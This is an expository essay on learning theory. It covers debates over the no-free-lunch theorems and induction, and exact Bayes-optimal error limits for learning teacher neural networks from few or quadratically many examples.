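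The result of spreading probability evenly also depends on what it is spread over. Two learners could both claim to have assumed nothing and still disagree after a coin lands heads ten times in a row. A learner that began by treating all biases of the coin as equally likely gives the next head a probability of 11/12, while one that began by treating all sequences of flips as equally likely gives it 1/2.

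Wolpert had a reply to this objection. Real targets surely don't have equal weight, but that alone doesn't tell us which algorithm to use. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calls the uniform distribution a tool for proving results about other distributions, and denies that the theorems advocate it. The more basic result is what he calls the inner product formula:

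expected error given the data = sum over targets f and predictors h of [P(f given the data) × P(h given the data) × error of h if f is the truth]

P(f given the data) describes only the world, and P(h given the data) describes only the learner. The learner does well if the two match. The next table applies the formula to the two untried kinds of oatmeal.

| Probabilities of NN, NT, TN, TT | Predict NN | Predict NT | Predict TN | Predict TT |
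|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In the row that starts with 0.4, the distribution isn't uniform and the two kinds are probably alike, yet no prediction beats any other. In the last two rows, one prediction is much better, but which one depends on the direction of the tilt. Wolpert proved that every algorithm again has the same average performance when the average is also taken evenly over all possible priors.

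I don't think this justifies the premise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that an even average over priors needs a justification as much as an even average over targets does. They add that Wolpert has to defend his weights before others have to defend theirs, and they doubt that "the probability of a learning situation" means anything. Even without weights, every procedure that takes only data as input still does badly in some situation where another procedure does well.

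*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) proves a strong result without assigning weights to the possible data sequences. A learner predicts the next bit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and succeeds if its predictions are all correct from some point on. After that point, its predictions determine the rest of the sequence, so each sequence on which it succeeds is fixed by a finite opening stretch. There are only countably many finite stretches (they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), but uncountably many infinite sequences, so the learner fails on all but countably many of them. Every learner also has an "evil twin", a method that succeeds only on sequences where the learner fails, such as the method that always predicts the opposite bit.

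### Do only unseen inputs count?

Wolpert's theorem excludes inputs that appeared in training, but most learning theory includes them. In large domains the choice makes little difference to expected error. Suppose an input consists of 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally common, and the learner has 100,000 examples. A 2006 result of Teemu Roos and colleagues then implies that the expected error with training inputs included differs from the expected error without them by less than one in ten million.

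This seems to produce a contradiction. Given a list of 1,000 classifiers, empirical risk minimisation outputs the one with the fewest training errors. By a standard guarantee, its expected error is within 0.006 of the best on the list, whatever the distribution. The reverse procedure outputs the classifier with the most training errors, and its expected error is within 0.006 of the worst. Yet averaged over all targets, both procedures have an error of 1/2.

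Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the paradox by examining the list of classifiers. If both procedures average 1/2, then the best and worst classifiers on the list must average within 0.006 of 1/2. Under equal weights, any list of 1,000 classifiers will almost certainly be useless. The reverse procedure can have the lower error, but by at most 0.012, and only on targets for which the list is useless. If one classifier on the list has an error of 0.1 and another has 0.9, the reverse procedure's error is almost 0.8 higher.

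Wolpert objects that such guarantees fix the target and average over data sets, whereas a learner knows the data and not the target. Turning such a guarantee into one that holds given the data requires a prior over targets, however large the domain. He is right, but one method can still sometimes win by a margin that the other never matches. Wolpert himself speculates that such "head-to-head" comparisons may one day justify cross-validation.

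### Algorithms that take more than data

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main objection is that algorithms such as empirical risk minimisation should be understood as taking two inputs, the data and a model that carries the user's assumptions. For empirical risk minimisation, the model is a class of classifiers, without which it can't produce an output. Bayesian learning similarly needs a prior, and cross-validation needs a list of methods. It then makes sense to ask whether an algorithm does well relative to whatever model it gets.

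Cross-validation and its opposite, anti-cross-validation, are far apart when judged against the best of the methods they choose from. In a simple version of cross-validation, the learner trains m methods on half of n examples and picks the one that does best on the other half. Its expected error exceeds that of the best method by at most √(ln m / n), or about 0.008 for 1,000 methods and 100,000 examples. Anti-cross-validation picks the method that does worst on the other half, and its expected error is within the same bound of the worst method's.

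This answers the claim that all algorithms are equally unjustified. It doesn't justify any particular prediction, because once its model is chosen, an algorithm is a rule that takes only data, and the theorem applies to it. The guarantees also assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that a user must justify the model by some earlier inference, which has assumptions of its own. This leads back to the problem David Hume raised in the eighteenth century, that past regularities don't logically imply future ones and that defending induction by its past success is circular.

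They also concede that the distinction is blurry for deep learning. A large neural network can represent almost any function, so we can infer little from the class about what the user assumes. Much of the bias comes from the training method, which favours some of the many networks that fit the data over others.

### Doing as well as the best available method

Schurz tries to answer Hume's problem of induction without assuming that the world is regular. His approach, called meta-induction, weights all available prediction methods by how well they have done so far. There is no proof that this will predict well, only that it will do almost as well as the best of those methods.

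Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives the version for log loss. Give each method i a starting weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and predict with the weighted mixture, updating the weights by Bayes' rule. The argument that limited the cost of a half-wrong prior to one bit then gives

total loss of the mixture − total loss of method i ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ)

With 16 equally weighted methods, the mixture never falls more than 4 bits behind the best one. This holds for sequences of any length, even if an opponent chooses them.

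The bound is consistent with no free lunch because it only limits the mixture's loss relative to the 16 methods. If all 16 predict badly, so does the mixture. An argument that Hilary Putnam gave in 1963 rules out extending the mixture to every method that a computer could run. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step, while a program that generates the same sequence loses nothing, so no program's loss can stay close to that of every other program.

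### Simplicity as the missing assumption

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed mixing all computer programs, using a prior that halves a program's weight with every extra bit of length. No computer can run the resulting predictor, but its total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most roughly the length of that predictor's program. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that this prior answers the no-free-lunch theorems. They say that the world is full of structure, and that it would be absurd to think that after many black ravens the next could just as well be white.

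*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, assumes a particular prior and finds that some algorithms are better than others under it. Wolpert replies briefly that this is consistent with the theorems. Ebtekar and colleagues, who favour universal induction, agree that past success can't justify the prior. Their counting proof also covers using earlier problems to learn what the next one will be like, because that is a learning problem too. In their toy model of evolution, a population that starts with every possible behaviour in equal numbers does no better than chance on a new test, however many earlier tests its members have survived.

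What counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it. Ebtekar and colleagues consider an unknown function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The rule f(x) = x fits these values and predicts f(0) = 0. The remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after division by 19 also fits, and predicts f(0) = 9. We find the first rule simpler, but a programming language could have a one-letter name for the second and need a long program for the first. Any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language.

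Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the theory's guarantee. The guarantee comes from giving every program some weight, and it holds for any choice of universal language up to a constant that can be arbitrarily large. Any computable method also counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor for some choice of language, so the advice to approximate it gives little guidance. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes a related point about models that fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. Their bias is a substantive assumption about which models are good, and calling it a preference for simplicity makes it sound like a general principle of method.

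Ebtekar and colleagues replace simplicity with accessibility. They let the programs in the mixture use everything the learner already has, such as its software, its stored data and the internet. They prove that a rival can beat this predictor only to the extent that the rival's code contains information about the data that the learner lacks. They also prove that no short program can create such information.

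This reply is the most convincing because it explains why we needn't worry about most of the rivals that the theorems allow. As the paper says, it still doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. The ideal predictor also remains impossible to run.

### Two floors for the same six labels

The learner in the oatmeal example has tried six kinds and found all of them bad. If all 256 targets are equally likely, no procedure can have an expected error below 0.5 on the two untried kinds.

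Now suppose there is an even chance that taste doesn't depend on the kind, in which case all eight kinds are T or all eight are N, with equal probability. Otherwise the 256 targets are equally likely, as before. After six N's, the first case is 32 times as likely as the second. The best prediction is then N for both untried kinds, with an expected error of 1/66, or about 0.015.

Both numbers are lower bounds for every learning procedure on the same data, and they differ only because the assumption about the world differs. A lower bound can be independent of the algorithm but not of that assumption, and even the no-free-lunch value of 0.5 depends on it. The textbook theorem avoids a prior by requiring a guarantee for every possible labelling, including those that look random.

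## Exact limits for neural-network targets with few data

The two lower bounds for the oatmeal came from two extreme assumptions about the target. Theorists often assume something in between, that the target is itself a neural network with random weights. The Bayes-optimal error can then be calculated exactly, at least for very large networks. This section covers the case of few data, where the number of examples is comparable to the number of inputs and therefore far below the number of weights.

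### Teachers and students

The opening section introduced the teacher-student setting, in which a "teacher" network labels the data for a "student". An input x is a list of d numbers, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). A two-layer teacher has p hidden units. Unit i forms a weighted sum wᵢ·x of the inputs and passes it through an activation function φ, such as tanh. The teacher then combines the hidden units with readout weights aᵢ:

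S = (1/√p) × sum over hidden units of aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x/√d)

y = f(S) + √Δ × noise

The readout function f shapes the output, and Δ is the variance of the label noise. Every weight comes from a standard Gaussian prior. The student receives n labelled examples and knows everything about this setup except the weights.

The best student averages the predictions of all possible teachers, weighted by their posterior probability. By the earlier posterior-mean argument, its error is a lower bound for anything trained on the same examples. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) note in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* that the average must be taken over predictions. A single network with the average weights usually does worse.

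The setting is credited to the physicists Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida, who applied it in 1989 to the perceptron, a one-layer network that outputs the sign of a weighted sum. Until then, physicists had mostly studied random labels. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) likewise replaced randomly defined rules with one defined by a reference perceptron, and the student network had to infer that rule from noisy examples.

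*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) compares random labels with labels from a teacher perceptron, for perceptrons whose weights are all +1 or −1. With random labels, weights that fit all the examples almost certainly exist below about 0.83 examples per weight and almost certainly don't exist above it. With a teacher, the teacher's own weights always fit, and it takes about 1.25 examples per weight before no other weights do.

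### The formula for one layer

The early results relied on the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets that often gives correct answers without a proof. Barbier and colleagues proved the formula for one-layer teachers, whose labels depend on a single weighted sum w·x/√d. Statisticians call these generalised linear models.

The proof lets n and d grow together while the ratio α = n/d stays fixed. If the weights have a mean square of 1, one number describes how much the student has learnt. This is the overlap q, the average product of a true weight and the student's best guess of it. It is 0 when the student has learnt nothing and 1 when the guesses are perfect. The logarithm of the probability that the student's model gives to the observed labels, divided by d, converges to

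max over q of min over r of [ψ(r) + αΨ(q) − rq/2]

The function ψ comes from the problem of estimating one weight from one noisy reading with signal strength r, and Ψ comes from the problem of predicting one label when a share q of the weighted sum's variance is already known. The formula turns a problem with d unknown weights into two problems with one unknown each. The q that solves the formula also gives the Bayes-optimal error, which is Δ + 1 − q for a linear readout and squared-error loss.

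The formula can produce very different learning curves. For the perceptron with weights of +1 and −1 and no label noise, the error falls gradually and then drops to zero at α ≈ 1.249. Counting bits gives a weaker limit of α = 1, because the d weights hold d bits and each label carries at most one, so perfect prediction needs at least d examples. Another teacher with the same kind of weights reaches this limit. It answers "yes" when the weighted sum is far enough from zero in either direction, with the cutoff chosen so that both answers are equally common. The best student does no better than guessing below α = 1 and predicts perfectly above it.

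### The 2023 theorem for two layers

A hidden layer makes the calculation much harder, because the student has to learn p × d weights inside a nonlinear function. Camilli and colleagues proved in 2023 that, with few enough examples, the hidden layer has no effect on the Bayes-optimal error beyond two numbers:

slope ρ = average of φ′(Z)

extra noise variance ε = average of φ(Z)² − ρ²

Here Z is a standard Gaussian variable and φ′ is the derivative of the activation. (The paper's definition prints ε² instead of ε, but its proof uses ε.) The matching one-layer model is

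y = f(ρ v·x/√d + √ε ξ) + √Δ × noise

where v is a list of d random weights and ξ is a new standard Gaussian variable for each example.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Inputs and weights are standard Gaussian.
- The labels contain some Gaussian noise.
- The activation is odd, meaning φ(−u) = −φ(u), with bounded first, second and third derivatives.
- The readout f is bounded, and so are its first and second derivatives.

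Under these assumptions, the mutual information between the data and the unknowns, per example, differs between the two models by at most a constant times

√[(1 + n/d) × (n/p + n/d^(3/2) + 1/√d)]

In the one-layer model, the unknowns include the weights v and the noise terms ξ. Whenever this expression goes to zero, the Bayes-optimal errors of the two models converge to the same value, which is given by the formula of Barbier and colleagues.

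### Why the hidden layer looks like noise

The activation is the sum of a linear part, ρu, and a remainder with variance ε. For tanh, ρ² is 0.367 and ε is 0.027. The remainder is a fixed function of the input, so a student could in principle learn it, but only by using its value at one input to predict its value at another.

For two inputs with correlation c, the product of their S values, averaged over all teachers, is ρ²c plus a contribution of at most ε|c|³ from the remainder. Two random inputs with 10,000 coordinates typically have a correlation of about 0.01, so the straight-line part contributes about 0.004 and the remainder less than 0.00000003. The remainder's value at one input therefore gives almost no information about its value at the other, just as with noise.

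A single teacher with p hidden units deviates from this average by order 1/√p for each pair of inputs. These deviations are small, but there are about n² pairs, so a proof has to show that the deviations together don't help a student learn the teacher.

### The proof by interpolation

Camilli and colleagues compare the two models by connecting them with a continuous family of intermediate ones. For each t between 0 and 1, the quantity inside the readout is

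√(1 − t) × S + √t × ρ v·x/√d + √(tε) × ξ

The proof interpolates between the two-layer network at t = 0 and the one-layer model at t = 1, and shows that the information per example barely changes between them.

The student in every intermediate model is given the recipe and the value of t, so it is Bayes-optimal. A random draw from the posterior therefore has the same statistical relation to the data as the true weights do. The resulting equations, which physicists call Nishimori identities, make one term in the rate of change exactly zero.

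The remaining terms nearly cancel for these particular values of ρ and ε. The network's linear part offsets the term with v, and its remainder offsets the extra noise ξ. What does not cancel gives the error term in the theorem.

That error term determines which sizes the theorem covers. The number of examples n can be proportional to the number of inputs d, or grow slightly faster, as long as it stays well below d^(5/4). The number of hidden units p must be far larger than n, because the error includes the term n/p. With 10,000 inputs and 10,000 examples, the theorem is useful for a hidden layer of many millions of units but not for one of 10,000.

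Convergence can also be slow. When n = d and the hidden layer is very wide, the error term shrinks in proportion to d^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many inputs.

The equivalence isn't expected to hold for a teacher with only a few hidden units, however large d is. The number of weights in such a teacher is a small multiple of d, and a number of examples proportional to d can be enough to learn its nonlinear shape.

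### A worked example with tanh

Suppose the teacher uses tanh, the readout is linear (f(S) = S), the label noise has variance 0.1, and there are as many examples as inputs. The 2025 extension described below covers this case, so the numbers here are exact limits for very large networks. The 2023 theorem doesn't apply because a linear readout is unbounded.

The equivalent model is linear regression with squared slope r = 0.367 and total noise variance s = 0.1 + 0.027 = 0.127. Without any data, a student can only predict zero, so its error is 0.367 + 0.127 = 0.494.

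The error after training follows from two equations. Let m be the average posterior variance of one weight of v, which starts at 1. The error on a new example is the noise plus the uncertainty that remains about the weights:

E = s + r × m

Each example is also a noisy reading of each single weight. For that reading, everything else in the label acts as noise with total variance E, namely the true noise and the uncertainty about the other weights. For Gaussian quantities, the inverse variances of independent readings add up. The prior contributes 1 and the n examples together contribute αr/E, so

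m = 1 / (1 + αr/E)

Putting this into the first equation with α = 1 gives

E² − sE − sr = 0, so E = ½ (s + √(s² + 4sr)) ≈ 0.289

This agrees with the one-layer formula, where the overlap q is 1 − m, or about 0.56.

The error of 0.289 is the sum of 0.100 from label noise (the Bayes error), 0.162 from uncertainty about the straight-line part of tanh, and 0.027 from the remainder of tanh. As α grows, with the number of examples still proportional to the number of inputs, the 0.162 shrinks to zero but the 0.027 stays, so the error approaches 0.127 rather than 0.100.

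The student learns so little about the hidden layer because the labels carry little information compared with the number of weights. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the teacher has about a million weights. A label with variance 0.494 and noise variance 0.1 carries at most 1.15 bits, so 1,000 labels carry at most about 1,150 bits about all the weights combined.

### Deeper networks

Camilli and colleagues couldn't tell in 2023 whether their proof would extend to networks whose layers grow in proportion to n and d. Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, had already used the replica method to conjecture the same equivalence for such networks of any depth. Their formula agreed well with results from sampling the posterior of a two-layer network with 1,000 inputs.

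Two years later they had a better one. Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, proved the conjecture for odd activations. The activation and the readout must both be odd and smooth with bounded first and second derivatives, but the readout itself no longer has to be bounded. The layers can have the same size as the data set. If dₘ is the smallest width in the network, counting the input, the difference in information per example is at most a constant times

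(1 + √(n/dₘ) + n/dₘ) / √dₘ

This bound goes to zero as long as n stays well below dₘ^(3/2). When n equals dₘ, halving the bound takes four times as many inputs and hidden units, compared with 16 times as many inputs in the earlier theorem.

The proof removes one layer at a time. A network with L hidden layers has the same limiting error as one with L − 1 hidden layers but a smaller slope and more noise. Repeating this step leaves a one-layer model. Each layer's slope and extra noise depend on the variance of the signal reaching it.

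With two tanh layers, the first still has a squared slope of 0.367. Its outputs have variance 0.394, so the second layer's inputs fall closer to the middle of the tanh curve, where it is straighter, and the second layer's squared slope is 0.583. The combined squared slope is 0.367 × 0.583 = 0.214, and the combined extra noise is 0.023. The table gives the Bayes-optimal error for both depths, with label noise of 0.1.

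| Examples per input | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.494 | 0.336 |
| 0.5 | 0.373 | 0.277 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.234 |
| 2 | 0.209 | 0.188 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.149 |
| 10 | 0.141 | 0.135 |
| Limit as the ratio grows | 0.127 | 0.123 |

The errors in the last column are lower only because the deeper teacher's outputs vary less. Relative to that variation, the deeper teacher is harder to learn. With one example per input, the best student accounts for 52% of the variance in the shallower teacher's noise-free output and 43% of the variance in the deeper teacher's.

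The widths of the hidden layers don't appear in the calculation, so doubling the width of every hidden layer leaves the limiting error unchanged, even though it doubles or quadruples the number of weights. Cui and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can learn more than a linear approximation of such a target from this many examples. Camilli and colleagues call this a "trivialisation" of deep networks and argue that theorists have to study much larger data sets to avoid it.

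### If the inputs aren't random

Real inputs such as photographs are very different from lists of independent Gaussian numbers. Camilli and colleagues deliberately chose unstructured inputs to isolate the effect of the architecture. The conjecture of Cui and colleagues is somewhat broader because it allows correlated Gaussian inputs, but the variation in those inputs must still be spread over a number of directions proportional to d.

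The explanation of why the hidden layer looks like noise relied on a typical correlation of about 0.01 between inputs. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.5 instead, the straight-line part of tanh contributes 0.18 and the remainder can contribute up to 0.003. That share is small but no longer negligible, and a student with many such pairs could start to learn the remainder. Real images are often this similar. *Information theoretic limits of learning a sparse rule* (Luneau, Macris and Barbier, 2020) mentions that the handwritten digits of the MNIST data set have 784 pixels but vary in only some tens of dimensions. A thousand such digits are comparable to the number of pixels but many compared with the number of dimensions that matter. The exact values in the table are therefore not lower limits for learning from images.

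### If the student doesn't match the teacher

No real learner is given the exact architecture behind its data. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) studies students given only partial information about the teacher's architecture, and calls the matched case, in which the student has the right model, the Nishimori line. A mismatch can't lower the average error, so the error floor still holds. But the exact formulas may not describe a mismatched student, because the Nishimori identities hold only when the student has the right model.

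A more serious problem is that the target may not resemble a network with Gaussian weights, and a different prior can greatly change the lowest achievable error. Luneau and colleagues studied one-layer teachers in which only k of the d weights are nonzero, where k is a small fraction of d that shrinks slowly as d grows. If the nonzero weights all have the same size, the best student's error stays at its maximum until the number of examples reaches a threshold, then drops to zero. For labels that give the sign of the weighted sum with almost no noise, their formula puts the threshold at about k log₂(d/k) examples, which is also roughly the number of bits needed to specify which k inputs matter. This threshold is far below d, whereas if all d weights are Gaussian, the best student still has a large error after d examples.

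### Equal errors on different data

The theorems compare two students, each trained on labels from its own teacher. Camilli and colleagues point out in both papers that equal errors don't show what would happen if the students swapped data sets. For example, a one-layer student trained on the deep network's labels might not reach the same error.

Cui and colleagues provide evidence that a linear method can reach the Bayes-optimal error, at least for regression. Their formula for the error of ridge regression, which penalises large weights, equals the Bayes-optimal error when the penalty is chosen correctly. The formula agreed with simulations in which ridge regression learnt from labels produced by a network with 500 inputs and hidden layers of 700 units.

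The two kinds of data set may still be distinguishable, because the theorems bound the difference in information per example, and a small difference per example can add up over a large data set. With n = dₘ, the 2025 bound on the total difference grows in proportion to √n. The results therefore support using the one-layer model to calculate the error, but they don't show that its labels can replace the network's labels for every other purpose.

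## Exact limits when examples are as many as weights

In the previous section's tanh example, the curved part of tanh looked like noise as long as the number of examples n grew only in proportion to the number of inputs d. It stops looking like noise when n is proportional to d². If the hidden layer's width p is proportional to d, the network has on the order of d² weights, so the numbers of examples and weights are comparable. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, point out that developers of language models also scale up training tokens and weights in equal proportion.

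Researchers who study this regime subtract the label noise from the errors they report, so the limiting error of 0.127 in that example becomes 0.027. They also define α as n/d² instead of n/d.

### Linear, quadratic and cubic parts

For Gaussian inputs, the Hermite expansion splits any activation into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the activation's total variance. The table gives these variances for four activations. Here u is a hidden unit's weighted sum of inputs, and ReLU keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

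| Activation | Linear part | Quadratic part | All higher parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(u) | 0.367 | 0 | 0.027 |
| tanh(2u) | 0.532 | 0 | 0.103 |
| ReLU | 0.250 | 0.080 | 0.011 |
| u² | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The teacher's output splits in the same way. Suppose the teacher has 150 inputs and 75 hidden units. The linear part of its output has 150 coefficients, one for each input. The quadratic part has 11,325, one for each pair of inputs, and the cubic part has 573,800. A student with a few hundred examples can estimate only the linear part, which is why the previous section's networks reduced to linear models. With 22,500 examples (α = 1), it can also learn much of the quadratic part, but it still can't estimate the cubic coefficients individually.

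But all these coefficients come from the same 11,250 hidden-layer weights. A student that worked out the weights could compute the cubic and higher-degree parts without learning them separately. With n proportional to d², the labels may carry enough information to do this, so the best student has two possible ways to improve on a linear model.

### Hidden units that square their inputs

Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, solved the case in which only the quadratic part exists. Each hidden unit squares its weighted sum:

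y = average over hidden units of (wᵢ·x/√d + noise)²

Multiplying out the squares leaves only products of two inputs. The coefficient for inputs j and k depends only on the average over hidden units of (weight on j) × (weight on k). These averages form a symmetric d × d matrix S, which is all a student needs to make predictions.

Many different sets of weights give the same S. Suppose two hidden units have weighted sums of 3 and 1, so their squares add up to 10. Replacing the units with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, changes the weighted sums to 2.83 and 1.41. Their squares are 8 and 2, which also add up to 10. Every rotation of this kind leaves all the labels unchanged, and the Gaussian prior makes all rotations equally likely, so no amount of data can reveal which weights the teacher has.

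The symmetry also reduces the number of examples that a student needs. A teacher with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units has 5,000 weights, but rotations account for 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 degrees of freedom, which leaves 3,775. For large networks without noise, Maillard and colleagues found that the error reaches zero at

α = κ − κ²/2 if κ ≤ 1, and α = ½ if κ ≥ 1

where κ = p/d. For κ = ½ this gives 0.375, or 3,750 examples for 100 inputs, in line with the count.

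The error before that point follows from a pair of equations much like those for tanh in the previous section. Let E be the mean squared error of the best estimate of S (the squared errors of all entries, added up and divided by d). Together, the n labels give as much information as a single copy of S blurred by Gaussian noise of some strength t:

t = (s + 2E) / (4α)

E = t − (4π²/3) × t² × ∫ ρₜ(y)³ dy

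Here s is the variance of the label noise after rescaling, and ρₜ is the distribution of the eigenvalues of the blurred matrix. In the first equation, the noise in the reading of each entry increases with the student's error in estimating S and decreases with more examples. The second equation is a known result of random matrix theory for the best way to remove such noise. Maillard and colleagues state the formula in an equivalent form and report κE, which is 1 for a student without data and 0 for one that recovers S exactly.

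Without noise, the error has a simple formula at both extremes of width. For very wide teachers, it is 1 − 2α, because S has about d²/2 unknown entries and each label determines one of them. For teachers whose width is a small fraction of d, the error depends on r, the number of examples per weight. It stays at 1 until r reaches ½, then follows 4r(1 − r), which falls to zero at r = 1.

Maillard and colleagues derived the formula with the replica method and sketched a proof. They also designed a fast algorithm whose error, in simulations with 100 and 200 inputs, was close to the one the formula gives. Xu, Maillard and colleagues then proved the formula in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (2025). They replaced the matrix of products of inputs with a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, showed that this doesn't affect the limit, and extended the one-layer theorem from the previous section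 to an unknown matrix. Their proof requires a small amount of extra noise on the output, and it doesn't cover a width of exactly d, for which one of the inequalities is missing.

Cui and colleagues conjectured that on the order of d² examples are enough to learn a two-layer network with about d² weights. The theorem of Xu and colleagues confirms this for any target that is a quadratic function of its inputs.

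### Other activations

Most activations have terms of degree higher than two, and these break the rotation symmetry. If the two hidden units above cube their weighted sums, the total is 27 + 1 = 28 before the rotation and 25.5 after it. The labels therefore depend on the individual units, which a student may be able to find.

Barbier and colleagues calculated the Bayes-optimal error for such teachers, with widths proportional to d and n proportional to d². Their calculation assumes that when the teacher and several networks drawn from the posterior receive the same new input, their outputs are jointly Gaussian, because each output sums contributions from many hidden units. Two numbers then describe the outputs, the variance of each and the covariance between any two. The optimal error is the variance minus the covariance.

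They found the covariance with the replica method, which calculates the average of ln Z over data sets, where Z is the probability that the student's model gives to the observed labels. Averaging a logarithm is hard, but ln Z is the limit of (Zˢ − 1)/s as s goes to zero. (For Z = 2 and s = 0.01, the expression is 0.696, and ln 2 is 0.693.) When s is a whole number, Zˢ describes s students that learn from the same data, and its average can be calculated. The method finds a formula for whole-number s and then lets s go to zero, a step that nobody has justified in general.

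The resulting formula depends on how closely the students resemble one another. As in the previous section, the teacher behaves like another draw from the posterior, so the same numbers describe how well a student knows it. Two kinds of overlap matter:

- R is the share of the quadratic part that the student has learnt.
- q is the overlap between a student's hidden unit and the matching teacher unit, which is 0 for unrelated weights and 1 for identical ones.

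The linear part needs no overlap of its own, since d² examples are more than enough to learn d coefficients. If the readout weights aᵢ average zero and have a mean square of 1, then

error = quadratic part × (1 − R) + average over hidden units of aᵢ² × [g(1) − g(qᵢ)]

where g(q) is the cubic part times q³, plus the fourth-order part times q⁴, and so on. A rough idea of the weights is not worth much here. With an overlap of 0.5, the student recovers one eighth of the cubic part.

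### From a quadratic approximation to the teacher's own units

With relatively few examples, every q is zero and the student's hidden units don't resemble the teacher's. The student learns the best quadratic approximation of the teacher and treats everything else as noise. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase because the error doesn't depend on the distribution of the teacher's hidden weights. Gaussian weights and weights of +1 or −1 give the same error, as long as their mean is 0 and their variance 1.

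For tanh(2u), which has no quadratic part, the error stays at 0.103 in this phase even with more data. For ReLU, the error falls as the student learns the quadratic part, but it can't go below 0.011.

The specialisation transition occurs at a critical value of α, above which the best student's hidden units begin to line up with individual teacher units. The cubic and higher parts become learnable, and for odd activations such as tanh(2u) the error drops suddenly. Units with larger readout weights line up first because they have more effect on the labels. In a teacher with readout weights of ±0.45 and ±1.34 and half as many hidden units as inputs, the weaker units specialise later, at α ≈ 5. When the readout weights are Gaussian, the transitions form a continuous succession.

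The limit is the same whether or not the student knows the readout weights. There are only p of them, compared with about d² hidden weights and examples, so knowing them changes the information per example by an amount of order 1/d.

### How well simulations support the theory

Barbier and colleagues compared the formula with simulations of a teacher with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units. They drew student networks from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which explores the space of weights by simulating a ball rolling over a landscape. The errors on 100,000 new inputs matched the theoretical curves for both ReLU and tanh(2u).

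They started the sampler near the teacher's weights, which no real learner knows. The match therefore confirms the error of a specialised student, but it doesn't show that a learner could find those weights. It also doesn't confirm where the transition happens, because near the transition a sampler can stay in a specialised state even when most of the posterior probability lies elsewhere. A sampler started from random weights can get stuck because of limits on computation rather than on information.

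The researchers also trained a random-feature model on the same data. The hidden weights in such a model are random and fixed, and only the readout weights are trained. With 33,750 hidden units, it had about three times as many trainable weights as the network had in total. Its error was still higher than that of the optimal network, because its hidden units could not adapt to the teacher.

They tested the Gaussian hypothesis directly by sampling ReLU networks with 300 inputs and 150 hidden units at α = 3. A function that summarises the joint distribution of the teacher's and student's outputs differed from its theoretical value by 1.5% on average.

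The formula may not be exact for every activation. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that it is exact for one hidden layer when the activation has no quadratic part, and they have a partial proof for a special case. With a quadratic part, the derivation replaces a distribution of matrices with a simpler one that has the same second moments, and the formula then appears to conflict with a proven result. For the u² activation and fewer hidden units than inputs, the equations seem to select a specialised student, which the rotation symmetry rules out. The two solutions differ by at most about 1% in the quantity used to choose between them, so numerical error may be responsible. The values for ReLU are therefore best treated as very good approximations.

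### Inputs from handwritten digits

The theory also covers correlated Gaussian inputs, provided the activation has no quadratic part. The correlations lower the optimal error. Non-Gaussian inputs should give the same error as Gaussian inputs with the same covariance, if the Gaussian hypothesis holds for them.

Barbier and colleagues tested this on the MNIST digits, shrunk to 12 × 12 pixels so that the sampler could handle them. With 144 inputs and 60,000 training images, α could go up to 2.9. A random tanh(2u) network supplied the labels instead of the digits' names. The theory agreed with the simulated errors except when there were few examples. They suggest the mismatch arises because a few directions in the images vary much more than the rest, which the formula ignores.

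This partly answers the previous section's worry about real images, at least for the inputs. But the labels in the test still came from a random network, and the lowest possible error on recognising the digits themselves depends on a target that nobody can write down.

### Why deeper targets need more data

For two hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues had to leave out activations with a quadratic part. In their solution, the second layer can't specialise until the first has. The student can also learn part of the product of the two weight matrices without knowing either matrix.

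With three or more hidden layers, the number of such products grows so fast that they solved the problem only for activations with no linear or quadratic part, such as tanh(2u) with its linear part removed. For these activations, all layers specialise at the same critical value of α, and the layers nearest the input have the highest overlap.

A deeper target also needs more examples per layer to reach the same error. Part of the reason is that a student given the first layer's weights still has to learn a target with one layer fewer, because for these activations the first layer's outputs are as good as fresh Gaussian inputs. A student without those weights can't do better. The second layer of a four-layer target is therefore at least as hard to learn as the first layer of a three-layer target.

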